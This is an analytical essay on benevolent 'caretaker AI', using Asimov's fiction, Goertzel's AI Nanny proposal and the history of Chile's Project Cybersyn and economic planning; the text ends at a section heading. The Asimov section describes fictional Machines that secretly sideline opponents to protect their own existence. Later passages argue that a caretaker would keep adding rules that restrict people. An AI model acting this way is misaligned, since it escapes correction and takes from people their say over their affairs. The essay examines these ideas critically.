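# What cybernetic planning experiments teach about benevolent AI stewardship of human affairs

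## The proposal for a benevolent AI caretaker

A caretaker AI is an AI system that has authority over matters of public importance and aims to benefit people. A program that recommends interest rates to a central bank doesn't qualify if the bankers feel free to ignore it, nor does a system that runs a country for its owner's profit. Nobody has built a caretaker AI, but novelists and AI researchers have described several, and between the 1950s and the 1980s a number of governments attempted something similar with the computers of their day. They tried to manage an economy, or in China the size of the population, by having a central office measure it, compare it with a target and correct it.

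Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with harmful goals. Suppose engineers solve that problem and build a caretaker AI that is both well-meaning and highly capable. The planning experiments bear on whether those qualities would be enough for it to manage human affairs well, because some of the people who ran the experiments had both, and historians can see what got in their way.

### Versions of the caretaker

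The most powerful caretaker in the literature is still the one in "The Evitable Conflict", a story set in 2052 from Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, work out what factories should make, where new plants should open and how many labourers a canal needs. Unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They have no police, and people follow their directions because the directions are good. The regional officials stay in office, though one of them admits that the job is largely a sinecure.

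The plot concerns some small errors. The steel industry has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine has fallen behind. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, considers the possible causes. No engineer can check a Machine, because its design came out of ten rounds in which each artificial brain did the calculations for a more complicated successor. False data seem unlikely to get in, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Some knowledge can't be entered as data. Experienced cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle, but they cannot explain what they are testing for. Byerley finally suspects that people are disobeying the Machines. Members of the Society for Humanity, a group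 that dislikes the Machines, turn up wherever there is trouble, and he proposes to outlaw it.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that he has things backwards, because the Machines also learn from disobedience. Once a Machine knows how far and in which direction a manager tends to stray from its instructions, it can adjust the next instruction so that disobeying it produces the right result. She thinks the errors are deliberate. In her view, the Machines have worked out that their own destruction would harm humanity, so they are moving their opponents out of influential posts as gently as they can. One factory owner loses his plant and becomes an engineer in his competitor's. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel, it replied only that "The matter admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes to mean that the explanation would make people unhappy. She concedes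 that all this is a guess. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war.

Asimov's story is more useful than most tales of robot rebellion because nothing has gone wrong by the Machines' own standard. Nobody is starving, but nobody can inspect the reasons for a decision or organise against it either. Calvin thinks that if the Machines concluded people would be happier in a pastoral or caste society, they would take humanity there without mentioning it. Asimov assumes away most of the practical obstacles. A Machine can correct for a wayward manager only if it already knows what the right outcome would be and how the manager will behave. History is a better guide than fiction to whether any planner can know these things.

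The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a caretaker as a serious proposal. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a way to hold off the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence starts to improve itself faster than people can foresee or steer. The "AI Nanny" would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which he regards as a modest margin. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems of buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals, and its builders would fix those goals in advance:

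- to leave its own goals alone, and to avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of things such as food, water and housing
- to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals
- to refrain from actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
- to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals
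- to give up control of the world within 200 years.

Goertzel chose the nanny metaphor because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But under the last item on the list, the AI Nanny would hand the world over to a more intelligent AI, with no provision for returning it to the people in its care. Goertzel calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary and adds that people could launch the system again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved. In the abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

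Goertzel's case rests on five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources. Human beings are becoming less able to watch for and prevent such dangers. An AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. A permanent or very long freeze on new technology would be undesirable. He presents the first four as empirical claims that are likely to be true and the fifth as a value judgement.

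The fourth premise looks the weakest. To follow its rules, the AI Nanny must judge what a strong majority would oppose if it knew the facts, and must tell sound criticism of its goals from unsound criticism. Builders who could make a machine do this reliably would already have solved much of the problem that the 200 years were meant for. Goertzel grants that nobody has a perfect way to specify the goals, and that the system might misread even the instruction to keep an open mind. He also considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and his only answer is "Oops." He defends the proposal by comparing it to government, which he says is also odious but which people tolerate because the alternatives are worse. He argues that critics of the AI Nanny should likewise offer a realistic alternative that is less odious.

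Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a narrower form of authority in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how people will support themselves once AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply. He writes that there could be a capitalist economy of AI systems, which then "give out resources" to humans according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He lists this without recommending it, alongside a universal basic income and the chance that human work will stay valuable in some way economists have not foreseen, and he expects all these arrangements to have plenty of problems. In a footnote he likens the economy to a chaotic system that people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way, then reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that firms such as Walmart and Uber are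 starting to gather enough central knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

Still, whoever decides what to reward in people also decides much about how they live, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), describes such an "AI parent" as close to a benevolent dictator. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, embraces the parental image. In August 2025 he proposed that companies give their models "maternal instincts", so that the models protect people as a mother protects a baby, according to Fortune (2025). In a later version, which BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports, AI mothers would replace AI executive assistants and would want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Hinton describes the AI's motive here, but not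 which decisions it would make or who could overrule it. He cites mother and baby as a case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, though that control is limited, since a baby can get itself fed by crying but has no say in where the family lives.

### Cybernetics and the feedback loop

The idea of steering a society by machine is as old as cybernetics, which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of its originators, described in 1948 as "control and communication in the animal and the machine" (quoted by the historian Medina in *Project Cybersyn*). Its central idea, applied to organisations as well as organisms and machines, is the feedback loop, a cycle in which a system measures results, compares them with a goal, acts, and measures again. A thermostat, the usual example, needs a thermometer, a setting and a working heater, but no theory of the weather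 or of insulation. This appeals to anyone who has to manage something too complicated to understand, because it suggests that ignorance does little harm if errors show up quickly and corrections take effect.

A Dominican friar named Dubarle applied the idea to politics in his review of Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, which *Le Monde* published on 28 December 1948, only weeks after the book came out (Triclot 2010, *La machine à gouverner*). Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect information about production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and calculate what was likely to happen next. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer all the others a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. He doubted that anyone would build it soon, because people react to results and so change the rules on which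 the predictions depend. He thought the predictions could be stable only if the mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or had enough good will to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. Both conditions hold for Asimov's Machines, which appeared two years later.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers. He thought the machines of his day were far too crude to take control of anybody. He worried instead about people who might use them to control everyone else, and about a public with plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant knowing which purposes are worth having. He compared a machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw in an old story, which grants a father's wish for a hundred pounds so literally that the money arrives as compensation for his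 son's death. He compared a machine that can learn to a spirit that a fisherman lets out of a bottle, because nothing obliges such a machine to decide as its makers would have.

For a caretaker AI the loop has more parts than a thermostat's. Take one that looks after a country's supply of medicines:

1. Reports: clinics, pharmacies and factories send in figures on illness, stocks and output.
2. Filter: the centre cannot attend to everything, so people or programs condense the reports and drop most of the detail.
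3. Model: from what remains, the system estimates how things stand and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
4. Goal: a rule ranks the predicted outcomes, for instance by the number of lives saved.
5. Command: the system sends instructions to those who must carry them out.
6. Result: people act, sometimes as instructed, and the supply of medicines changes.
7. Correction: fresh reports show how far the result fell short, and the system adjusts its commands, its model or, if somebody has the power to insist, its goal.

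The caretaker's benevolence belongs almost entirely to the fourth part, and most of what people call intelligence belongs to the third. Strength in those two parts does not correct faults in the others. For example, an excellent model given false reports produces a precise plan that does not fit the country's actual conditions.

### Planning history as evidence

Under central planning, one authority allocates an economy's resources by instruction instead of leaving this to market exchange. In a market, a tractor factory that needs steel buys it, and buys less when the price goes up. Under central planning, an office orders a mill to make a set amount of steel and deliver it to the factory. The office therefore needs reports from the mill, an estimate of what tractors are worth, and a way to notice when the steel fails to arrive. A caretaker AI in charge of the same economy would have to do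 the same work. This makes two earlier projects relevant. Soviet engineers proposed a nationwide computer network called OGAS for managing the economy, and Chile's socialist government began Project Cybersyn in 1971 to help it manage newly nationalised industries.

The planning failures most relevant to a caretaker AI are those that would still have happened if the planners had been able to calculate a million times faster and had cared more about the public. A shortage caused by slow arithmetic does not count against such an AI, because faster calculation would have prevented it. Nor does a shortage caused by a corrupt minister, because a minister who cared more about the public would have prevented it.

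The comparison is weak in several places. The planners were humans with careers, rivals and superiors to fear. Goertzel insists that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems. If he is right, part of the historical record doesn't apply to an AI. But his point covers only the caretaker itself, because the managers, doctors and parents who report to it would still be human, unless machines had replaced the managers too.

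Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes but offered the Cybersyn team time on only one, according to Medina, so the team linked the factories to it by telex, a network of remote typewriters. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that the software would now run on anyone's phone. He also warns against reading too much into the project. It was "in no sense a planning system", because it was meant to alert managers and officials to trouble and leave the solutions to them, and the military coup of September 1973 ended it. Cybersyn therefore doesn't prove that rule by computer works or that it fails.

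Computers have since become far more capable. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems carry out long jobs on their own, including programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for decades. Wiener's reassurance that the machine was too crude to dominate anyone no longer holds. Arguments against a caretaker AI also fail if they depend on scarce computing power or on computers being unable to make sense of untidy written evidence.

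History may also make the caretaker look safer than it would be. No planner of the last century had the surveillance or robots that Goertzel lists, and people who objected to a plan could generally find some way to obstruct it. In October 1972, thousands of Chilean truck owners stopped work, which led to a state of emergency. A caretaker AI with its own trucks would have kept goods moving, so the owners would have needed another way to protest.

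## Filtering information for the centre: Ashby's law and Project Cybersyn

A ministry that runs several hundred factories cannot read everything their managers know, so somebody has to shorten the reports before they reach the minister. Shortening them makes some situations that differ in the factory look identical to the minister. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, worked out the minimum control that a controller must lose when it cannot tell such situations apart. In 1971 Chile's government hired one of Ashby's followers, the British management consultant Stafford Beer, to design a reporting system for its newly nationalised industries, and Beer based the design on Ashby's result.

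### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby measured complexity by variety, the number of distinct states that a system can be in. His law applies to a regulator, which means anything that acts to keep some result within limits, such as a thermostat, a nurse or a planning office. A disturbance arrives, the regulator makes a response, and the two together produce an outcome. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, writes the law as a ratio:

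variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances ÷ variety of responses

It holds on one condition. If the regulator keeps making the same response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes.

A dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a disturbance moves the pointer to one of them, each equally likely. An operator who wants the pointer at 0 sees where it lands and can either leave it there or give it half a turn. Her best policy is to leave it at 0, 1, 2 or 3 and turn it from 4, 5, 6 or 7, so that it always ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No policy leaves fewer than four possible outcomes. With eight disturbances and two responses, she has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances. Since the same response to different disturbances leaves the pointer in different places, those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes.

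Engineers often do the same calculation in bits, where each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Eight disturbances amount to 3 bits and two responses to 1 bit, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety, or four positions, remain in the outcome. If some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, replaces the count. The entropy of the outcomes is then at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the entropy of the responses.

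Whether four outcomes are too many depends on the goal. If any position from 0 to 3 will do, the operator's two responses are enough, but if only 0 will do, she needs eight. A stricter goal therefore requires a regulator with more responses. The operator also has to know where the pointer is. If she can't see the dial, she does no better with eight responses than with none. Suppose she relies on an assistant who reports only which pair the pointer is in (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7). Even with eight responses, she can't reduce the outcomes below two, because she has to treat both members of a pair alike. Identifying the pointer's position takes 3 bits and the assistant's report carries 2, so 1 bit remains, which corresponds to two outcomes.

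Shalizi, in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences. Ashby's slogan for it, quoted by the Cybernetics Society, was "only variety can destroy variety". The slogan is stronger than the theorem. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food, which copes with a complicated environment even though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. Much variety also disappears without any regulator. A pharmacy with a month's stock does not run out when a delivery comes a day or a week late. Both delays have the same outcome, so Ashby's condition fails and the bound is lower, which means that planners with large reserves need to know less.

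### Beer's two remedies

Beer mocked the usual demand for control, "give me a simple control system; one that cannot go wrong", because a simple control has too few responses for a complicated world. He defined control as self-regulation, a system's ability to adapt and survive, and regarded ordinary command as a crude form of coercion. A manager could treat each department as a black box, watching its inputs and outputs without knowing how it worked inside.

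That still leaves the manager with far less variety than the firm, and the firm with far less than its surroundings. Beer had two remedies. The lower levels can filter what goes up by settling most problems themselves and passing on only those they can't solve. The centre can also add capacity below. If a health ministry gives every district pharmacist a budget and the right to substitute one drug for another, that single decision lets the pharmacists respond in thousands of different ways. Espejo gives a similar example, in which people deal with more of their health problems locally and leave less for the health service to handle.

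A government can also filter more harshly, by restricting what people do instead of what gets reported. It might permit only three kinds of shoe or forbid factories to trade with each other. Espejo writes that managers often handle complexity through this sort of coercion, and he thinks both the Soviet system and today's capitalist hierarchies do it. By Ashby's inequality, such a ban is as good a solution as a well-run pharmacy network.

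Beer arranged his filters in what he called the Viable System Model, which he based on the human nervous system. It has five levels, and for Chilean industry they would have looked roughly like this:

1. System One is the factories, which do the work and solve most of their own problems.
2. System Two is the contact among factories that stops them from getting in each other's way, for instance over the use of trucks.
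3. System Three is the management of the whole sector from day to day. It shares out resources and steps in where a factory cannot cope.
4. System Four looks outwards and ahead, at new techniques, export prices and likely shortages.
5. System Five decides what the organisation is for, and settles conflicts between present needs and future ones.

Every part is also a viable system with five levels of its own, so the same diagram fits an industry, a factory in that industry, and a workshop in that factory. The three lower levels pass up only the most important information, so people at the upper two have time to think.

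In November 1971 Beer explained the model to Chile's president, Salvador Allende, after what Medina describes as ten days of frantic work with a small Chilean team. Beer meant to say that System Five was the president, but by his account Allende spoke first and said "at last, the people". It was a good answer, but the diagram doesn't show how nearly ten million people could act as a level of management.

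The model was also hard to apply. Espejo, who became operations director of the Chilean project, recalls that the team could not tell from Beer's book whether quality control in a factory belonged to System One, Three or Four, or whether a finance department could count as an autonomous unit. They asked Beer or worked it out for themselves. Because the model fits a cell, a firm and a state equally well, it leaves a great deal to the judgement of the person applying it.

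### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that their paper's title states in full, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System*. The theorem seems to rule out any good regulator that works without a model, yet a thermostat works without a model of the weather.

The proof concerns a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises their entropy. Suppose such a regulator responded to the same state of the system in two different ways at different times. If the two responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by settling on one of them. If they led to the same outcome, the second response would be a needless complication. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed correspondence between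 states and responses a model.

The dial operator's rule, to leave the pointer at 0 to 3 and turn it from 4 to 7, is already a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, though it predicts nothing and could be written as a list on a card. Readers usually take the theorem to make a much stronger claim, that a successful controller must contain a picture of the world with which it can predict events. Conant and Ashby encouraged this reading themselves, with a corollary that a brain must learn "by the formation of a model (or models) of its environment". The regulator in the proof also receives the state of the system directly, whereas a government has to infer it from reports. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* has since revisited the 1970 paper using later work in nonlinear dynamics and information theory.

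The theorem therefore does not support the idea that a caretaker AI must understand a society to run it, and it does not imply that a caretaker with a detailed model of the society would run it well.

### What Chile planned, built and used

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development corporation, invited Beer to Chile. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies (Medina 2015, *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*). It had little experience of running factories, and it wanted them to produce more. Meanwhile, the United States was cutting off Chile's credit. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina 2006) describes the project's purpose as managing the transition from capitalism to socialism. Beer's proposal was more modest. He promised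 a preliminary system that would begin to help with actual decisions by March 1972, four months after his arrival.

The system's four main parts were a telex network, a program called Cyberstride, an economic simulator called CHECO and an operations room. Beer also wanted meters on which the public could register its satisfaction. The fullest history is Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), and Shalizi's assessment of each part draws mainly on it.

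The telex network came closest to what Beer had planned. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. Medina credits this find with letting work start without imports. Each factory was to send ten or twelve figures a day on such things as raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers in attendance, which served as a measure of workers' satisfaction. Operators typed the figures by hand. Engineers had to decide in advance which figures mattered, and nobody at the centre would see the rest.

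By May 1973 the team had brought 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises into the project "to some degree", and these earned about half of the sector's revenue. A much lower count, of about twenty factories, includes only those that engineers had modelled and connected to the data processing. The counts differ because a manager could have a telex machine long before the computer processed any data from his plant. To model each factory, the project could spare one engineer, who went there and drew a flowchart of the whole production process, with a quantity on every link, to find the bottlenecks.

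Cyberstride, the program that analysed the figures, used a method published in 1971 by two British statisticians, Harrison and Stevens, to distinguish lasting changes from temporary fluctuations. Suppose that a mill normally makes 100 tonnes and reports 80. The drop may be a temporary anomaly, a step down to a new level, or the start of a linear or exponential decline. The program gives each explanation a probability. When the next figure arrives, it uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities, raising that of the explanation under which the figure was most likely. A second report of 99 tonnes points to an anomaly, 81 to a step and 60 to a decline. The program then uses the favoured explanation to forecast future output, in the hope that managers can act before a shortage occurs.

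The method was sound and up to date, but it needs at least one further reading to interpret a surprising one, and in Chile readings arrived slowly. The London office of the consultants Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of the program, which produced its first results in mid-March 1972, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. Espejo recalls delays of a few days between factory and report, which the team called "almost real time". Shalizi judges that the lag made the program a complete flop at catching problems early. Both may be right, since a few days was a great improvement on the monthly and yearly printed reports that Beer hoped to replace, but still too slow to help a factory that would run out of fuel before the report arrived.

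Late warnings also discouraged the people who supplied the data. Factory managers had more urgent things to do than feed a system that reported what they already knew, and *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* describes them as not convinced that the system deserved their full co-operation. Espejo and his colleague Benadof had no authority to make them co-operate. Medina concludes that changing the habits of people in the factories was at least as hard as building the network or writing the software.

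Beer intended CHECO to meet the needs of System Four. He called it "the government's experimental laboratory", where officials could test a policy on a simulated economy and see its effects over several years. The team built some models, but Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted them. He also thinks it would have been extremely hard to connect them to the data that came in by telex. A dozen daily numbers from a textile mill are little help in modelling inflation or the price of copper.

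The operations room is the best-remembered part of Cybersyn because photographs of it look like a science-fiction film set. It had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, and screens on the walls. Beer described it as a "control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship", and he wanted controls that a worker could use without knowing how to type. Slide projectors behind the walls displayed the charts. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand, so the room could display only what they had had time to draw. Allende visited a prototype at the end of 1972, and in September 1973 he asked the team to move the room to the presidential palace, apparently because he wanted to be closer to the telex centre. Espejo concedes that the room had many ways to show information but few ways to send out decisions.

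Beer's satisfaction meters never got past a handful of prototypes. He called them algedonic meters, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. A citizen listening to a minister on television would turn a knob towards one or the other, and the government would see the total at once. The idea is appealing, but it's also the most drastic filter in the design, since it reduces everything a person thinks about a policy to the position of a knob. The minister would learn from a low reading that people were unhappy, but not whether they objected to the policy's aim, its cost or the minister.

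### The strike of October 1972

Cybersyn's one real test was the truck owners' stoppage, which had nothing to do with detecting bottlenecks. The stoppage grew to involve some 40,000 drivers, and food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about thirty-five people: the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the governing parties and union representatives. Smaller centres handled transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and supplies. Telex machines and a secret telephone network with eighty-four numbers connected the centres.

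Beer estimated that the telex network carried 2,000 messages a day. Twenty machines ran in the industrial centre at CORFO. A manager running out of fuel sent a message, and the centre passed it to other enterprises that might have some to spare. Officials learned which roads were open and where the trucks they controlled were. Gustavo Silva, who worked on energy supply at CORFO, remembered bringing goods into Santiago with only about 200 trucks. He valued the machines most for their paper record, which let people go back and see what had gone wrong.

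None of this needed Cyberstride, the simulator or the operations room, and Shalizi remarks that telegrams would have worked as well. Flores himself said "Forget technology" and credited a network of normal people. Medina thinks this understates the machines' role, because people in the palace could not have reached the whole country quickly without them. Still, the filtering in October was the opposite of what Beer had planned. Instead of a dozen agreed numbers a day, people sent whatever they judged urgent, in words, and others who understood the words acted on them. Meanwhile, without orders from any command centre, workers defended factories against attack, adapted machines to new jobs and set up their own networks to deliver goods to neighbourhoods. Beer recognised this as self-organisation and was delighted.

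The strike ended in a political bargain in which Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet and made temporary concessions to conservatives, though popular accounts sometimes credit the network. By keeping some goods moving, the network probably gave him more time and a stronger bargaining position, but it could not secure his opponents' agreement. After October, Flores came to think that even a complete Cybersyn would do nothing about inflation, hoarding, the loss of foreign credit or the threat of a coup.

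### The rule that gave factories time

Beer knew that a system for monitoring factories could become a way to order them around, so he included a safeguard. When Cyberstride found a figure outside its normal range, the warning was to go first to the factory concerned. If the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time, the program would alert the level above, and so on up to the government. The rule follows from Ashby's law because it leaves most problems to the people with the most responses available. It also protects managers from a minister who could send them orders by telex.

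The staff did not keep to the waiting period. Medina found from the project's telexes that, when an indicator went out of range, someone at the computer centre told the factory, the telex room at CORFO and Espejo's directorate "all at the same time". She observes that someone from the telex room could bypass the safeguard just by walking down the hall. Her later article describes the waiting period as part of the system's design but does not mention the simultaneous alerts, so a reader who saw only that article would think the safeguard had worked.

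There's no sign of a plot in this. In a country short of fuel and spare parts, a clerk who knows that a plant is in trouble and keeps quiet for two days looks negligent. Beer made a similar argument when he defended alerts to higher management by saying that the body politic could not risk a part that failed to act. A caretaker AI would be under the same pressure, and its concern for people would make the pressure stronger. If it sees that a clinic has ordered the wrong vaccine, it can calculate the harm to patients from each hour that it waits for the clinic to notice. It would find it much harder to measure the benefit of waiting, which is that the clinic still knows how to correct its own orders.

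A stronger safeguard would keep the data away from the centre. Because the software now fits on a phone, Shalizi sees no obvious reason for the figures to leave the factory, except to feed some useful model of the whole economy. Chile couldn't analyse the data locally in 1972 because the project had only one computer. When a factory detects its own problems, nobody else knows about them yet, so its head start doesn't depend on the centre keeping a promise not to look.

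The rule also left open who decided what counted as trouble. Beer wanted the workers to decide. In a December 1972 report he proposed that they should control Cybersyn and build the models of their own factories, since nobody was better qualified to model a factory than "the man whose life is spent working in it". Espejo writes that the engineers agreed on the indicators with managers and workers. Medina describes a much smaller role for the workers, with engineers and operations researchers setting the alert ranges almost entirely by themselves. Some of the engineers' techniques, such as timing each step of a job, came from a style of factory management that had long been used to take control away from workers.

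Even Beer's proposal had a drawback he seems not to have considered. Once workers have put what they know into a model, management has the model and needs them less. Medina adds that workers' representatives tend to become administrators and drift away from the workforce. Handing Cybersyn to "the workers" would in practice have put a few representatives in control of it.

### Competing verdicts on Cybersyn

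Shalizi concludes that a finished Cybersyn would have been an early dashboard, a display that tracks indicators and flags unusual values. A dashboard can be useful if it measures the right quantities, people enter them honestly and somebody can act on the warnings. But Cyberstride did not choose what to produce or compare the costs of different ways to produce it, so it could not have replaced a market. All the computing also took place on one machine in Santiago, so Cybersyn was neither planning nor decentralised, although it is commonly described as both. The record that Medina assembled supports Shalizi on nearly every point.

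Medina instead asks whether engineers can build political values into a machine. She thinks Chile shows both how much a government can inspire them to try and how weakly the values hold. Most of Cybersyn's protections depended on people using it as agreed, and others could use it differently. In February 1973 *New Scientist* warned that Beer might have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". Medina considers that overstated, given what the system could do. But soon afterwards Beer reported invitations from Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments, to build something similar, and complained of the false position this put him in. Before one of Beer's lectures, Espejo had warned that governments might use cybernetics for repression if it dealt only with control and ignored power. Beer answered, "I cannot write the next book in this one lecture."

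Medina is too generous to Cybersyn when she writes that it accomplished the same task as Soviet economic cybernetics with far less data. Soviet designers collected their mass of data to improve plans, and Cybersyn made no plans. It alerted managers to problems, which takes less information than planning, so using less data didn't make it more efficient at the same task.

Espejo considers the Viable System Model Cybersyn's lasting contribution, and says critics who dwell on slow data and hand-drawn slides miss it. A later project in Uruguay lends him some support. In the 1980s a team there built a similar system for the president's office, using the same forecasting method. It gave the president a good view of the country's indicators and impressed Espejo, but he found no discussion of the balance of power between the government and the companies. He thinks such systems appeal to executives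 because they increase executive power. On his evidence, Cybersyn's tools for informing the centre spread most easily, while its restraints on the centre need leaders who want them. Chile's experience can't show whether the model would have worked, because Chile never ran its economy by it.

Beer saw himself as making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and it frustrated him that people treated Cybersyn as a set of gadgets when he wanted to change how the government was organised. His own maxim, that the purpose of a system is what it does, is a useful guard against judging a system by its designer's hopes, though taken literally it would make every breakdown intentional. In practice, Cybersyn helped a government move freight during a strike and let officials in Santiago hear about trouble in a factory as soon as the manager did, but it did not devolve power to anybody.

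Two members of Allende's government later disagreed about whether Ashby's law explained its fall. Sergio Bitar, the former minister of mining, argued that the government had dismantled the market's self-regulation, which increased the variety it had to deal with, and had not built its own controls fast enough. This account is plausible, but nobody measured the variety on either side, and any government that loses control can be said afterwards to have had too little variety. Flores, who had known the theory better than anyone else in the cabinet, rejected Bitar's account. He said his problem had been "the configuration of reality, persuading other people". Even if a minister has the right response to every disturbance, he can fail because half the country does not want him to make it.

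### What greater AI capacity would change

In Chile the centre had so few responses that it had to discard almost all the information it could have used. AI makes the largest difference here. A caretaker AI could read every report in full, including the manager's note explaining why Tuesday's figure looks odd, and could send a different instruction to each factory or patient. Espejo expects AI and related technology to let organisations respond to individual needs in real time instead of to averages. In the dial example, the operator who had two responses now has eight or eight thousand, which reduces the lower limit on the variety of outcomes. Much of the case for crude national averages and uniform rules rested on the limits of clerks and mainframes, and that part no longer holds.

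The same limits also protected people's privacy. Medina points out that a system which collects ten or twelve figures a day leaves most of what happens in a factory invisible to the state, which she calls a layer of privacy. Nobody had to enforce it, because operators could not type any faster. A caretaker AI, by contrast, would collect only what it needs by choice or because a law required it to.

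But only the responses that take effect count in Ashby's formula, however many the regulator can think of. A caretaker that devises a thousand delivery schedules but has one lorry still has too little variety. The managers who receive its instructions may also ignore them, as Cybersyn's did. Intelligence can't restore a distinction that the reports have lost, either. If the operator's assistant tells her only which pair the pointer is in, she will face two possible outcomes however clever she becomes, unless she finds another source of information. Some distinctions are lost because nobody can put them into a report, and others because somebody prefers to leave them out.

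Disturbances can multiply as well. Beer's critics and colleagues both noticed that a population, unlike a boiler, has purposes of its own. As Medina puts it, truly controlling another person requires being able to answer every attempt at subversion. If a caretaker AI becomes better at anticipating what people do, people with their own AI systems become better at acting in ways it doesn't anticipate. Ashby's bound depends on the ratio between the variety of disturbances and the caretaker's capacity to respond, so a thousandfold gain in that capacity may leave the bound unchanged.

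A caretaker could escape that race by limiting what people can do. It might keep patients near the clinics that expect them, or allow only businesses whose needs it can forecast. Every such rule would make the remaining disturbances easier to handle, so outcomes would fall within the target more reliably. A well-meaning caretaker that had learned to measure its success by that reliability would have a reason to keep adding rules.

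## Computing a consistent plan

Even a ministry with complete and truthful reports has to calculate how much of each product industry will use, on top of what the public wants. If households need 50 units of fuel, the country has to produce more than 50, because steel mills burn fuel. The fuel industry also needs steel, so producing more fuel takes more steel, which in turn takes more fuel. In a consistent plan, the output of every product covers both its final users and the industries that use it up.

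### Leontief's equation

The economist Wassily Leontief turned this into a calculation in the 1930s. He started from an input–output table, which lists how much of each product industry uses up in making one unit of every other product. For a country with two products it might look like this:

| | To make one unit of fuel | To make one unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Steel used up | 0.4 | 0.1 |

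Call the table A, the total outputs x, and the final demand d, which is what households, hospitals and other final users should receive. Then

x = Ax + d

In words, total output equals what industry uses up plus what is left for final use. Suppose final demand is 50 units of fuel and 20 of steel. Writing x₁ for the output of fuel and x₂ for the output of steel, the planner has to solve

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 50
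x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 20

The only solution is 85 units of fuel and 60 of steel. The fuel industry burns 0.2 × 85 = 17 units of its own fuel and the mills burn 0.3 × 60 = 18, which leaves 50. Together they use 34 + 6 = 40 units of steel, which leaves 20.

A computer can reach the same answer by repeated correction. It starts with orders for 50 units of fuel and 20 of steel. Producing those amounts uses up 16 units of fuel and 22 of steel, so it raises the orders to 66 and 42, then to 75.8 and 50.6. The remaining error roughly halves each round, and after ten rounds both orders are within 0.05 units of the solution. The orders settle only because this economy makes more than it uses up. With much larger numbers in the table, every round would add more than the one before, and no level of output would leave anything for final users.

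Now suppose one entry is wrong, and a unit of steel really takes 0.4 units of fuel instead of 0.3. The planner still orders 85 units of fuel and 60 of steel. The mills burn 24 units of fuel, so only 44 are left for final use instead of 50. If officials insist on delivering the promised 50, the mills get only 18 units of fuel and can make only 45 units of steel. Industry needs 38.5 of those, so steel for final use falls from 20 units to 6.5. The correct orders would have been about 94.6 units of fuel and 64.3 of steel, so the error in one entry made both targets too low.

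### Kantorovich and shadow prices

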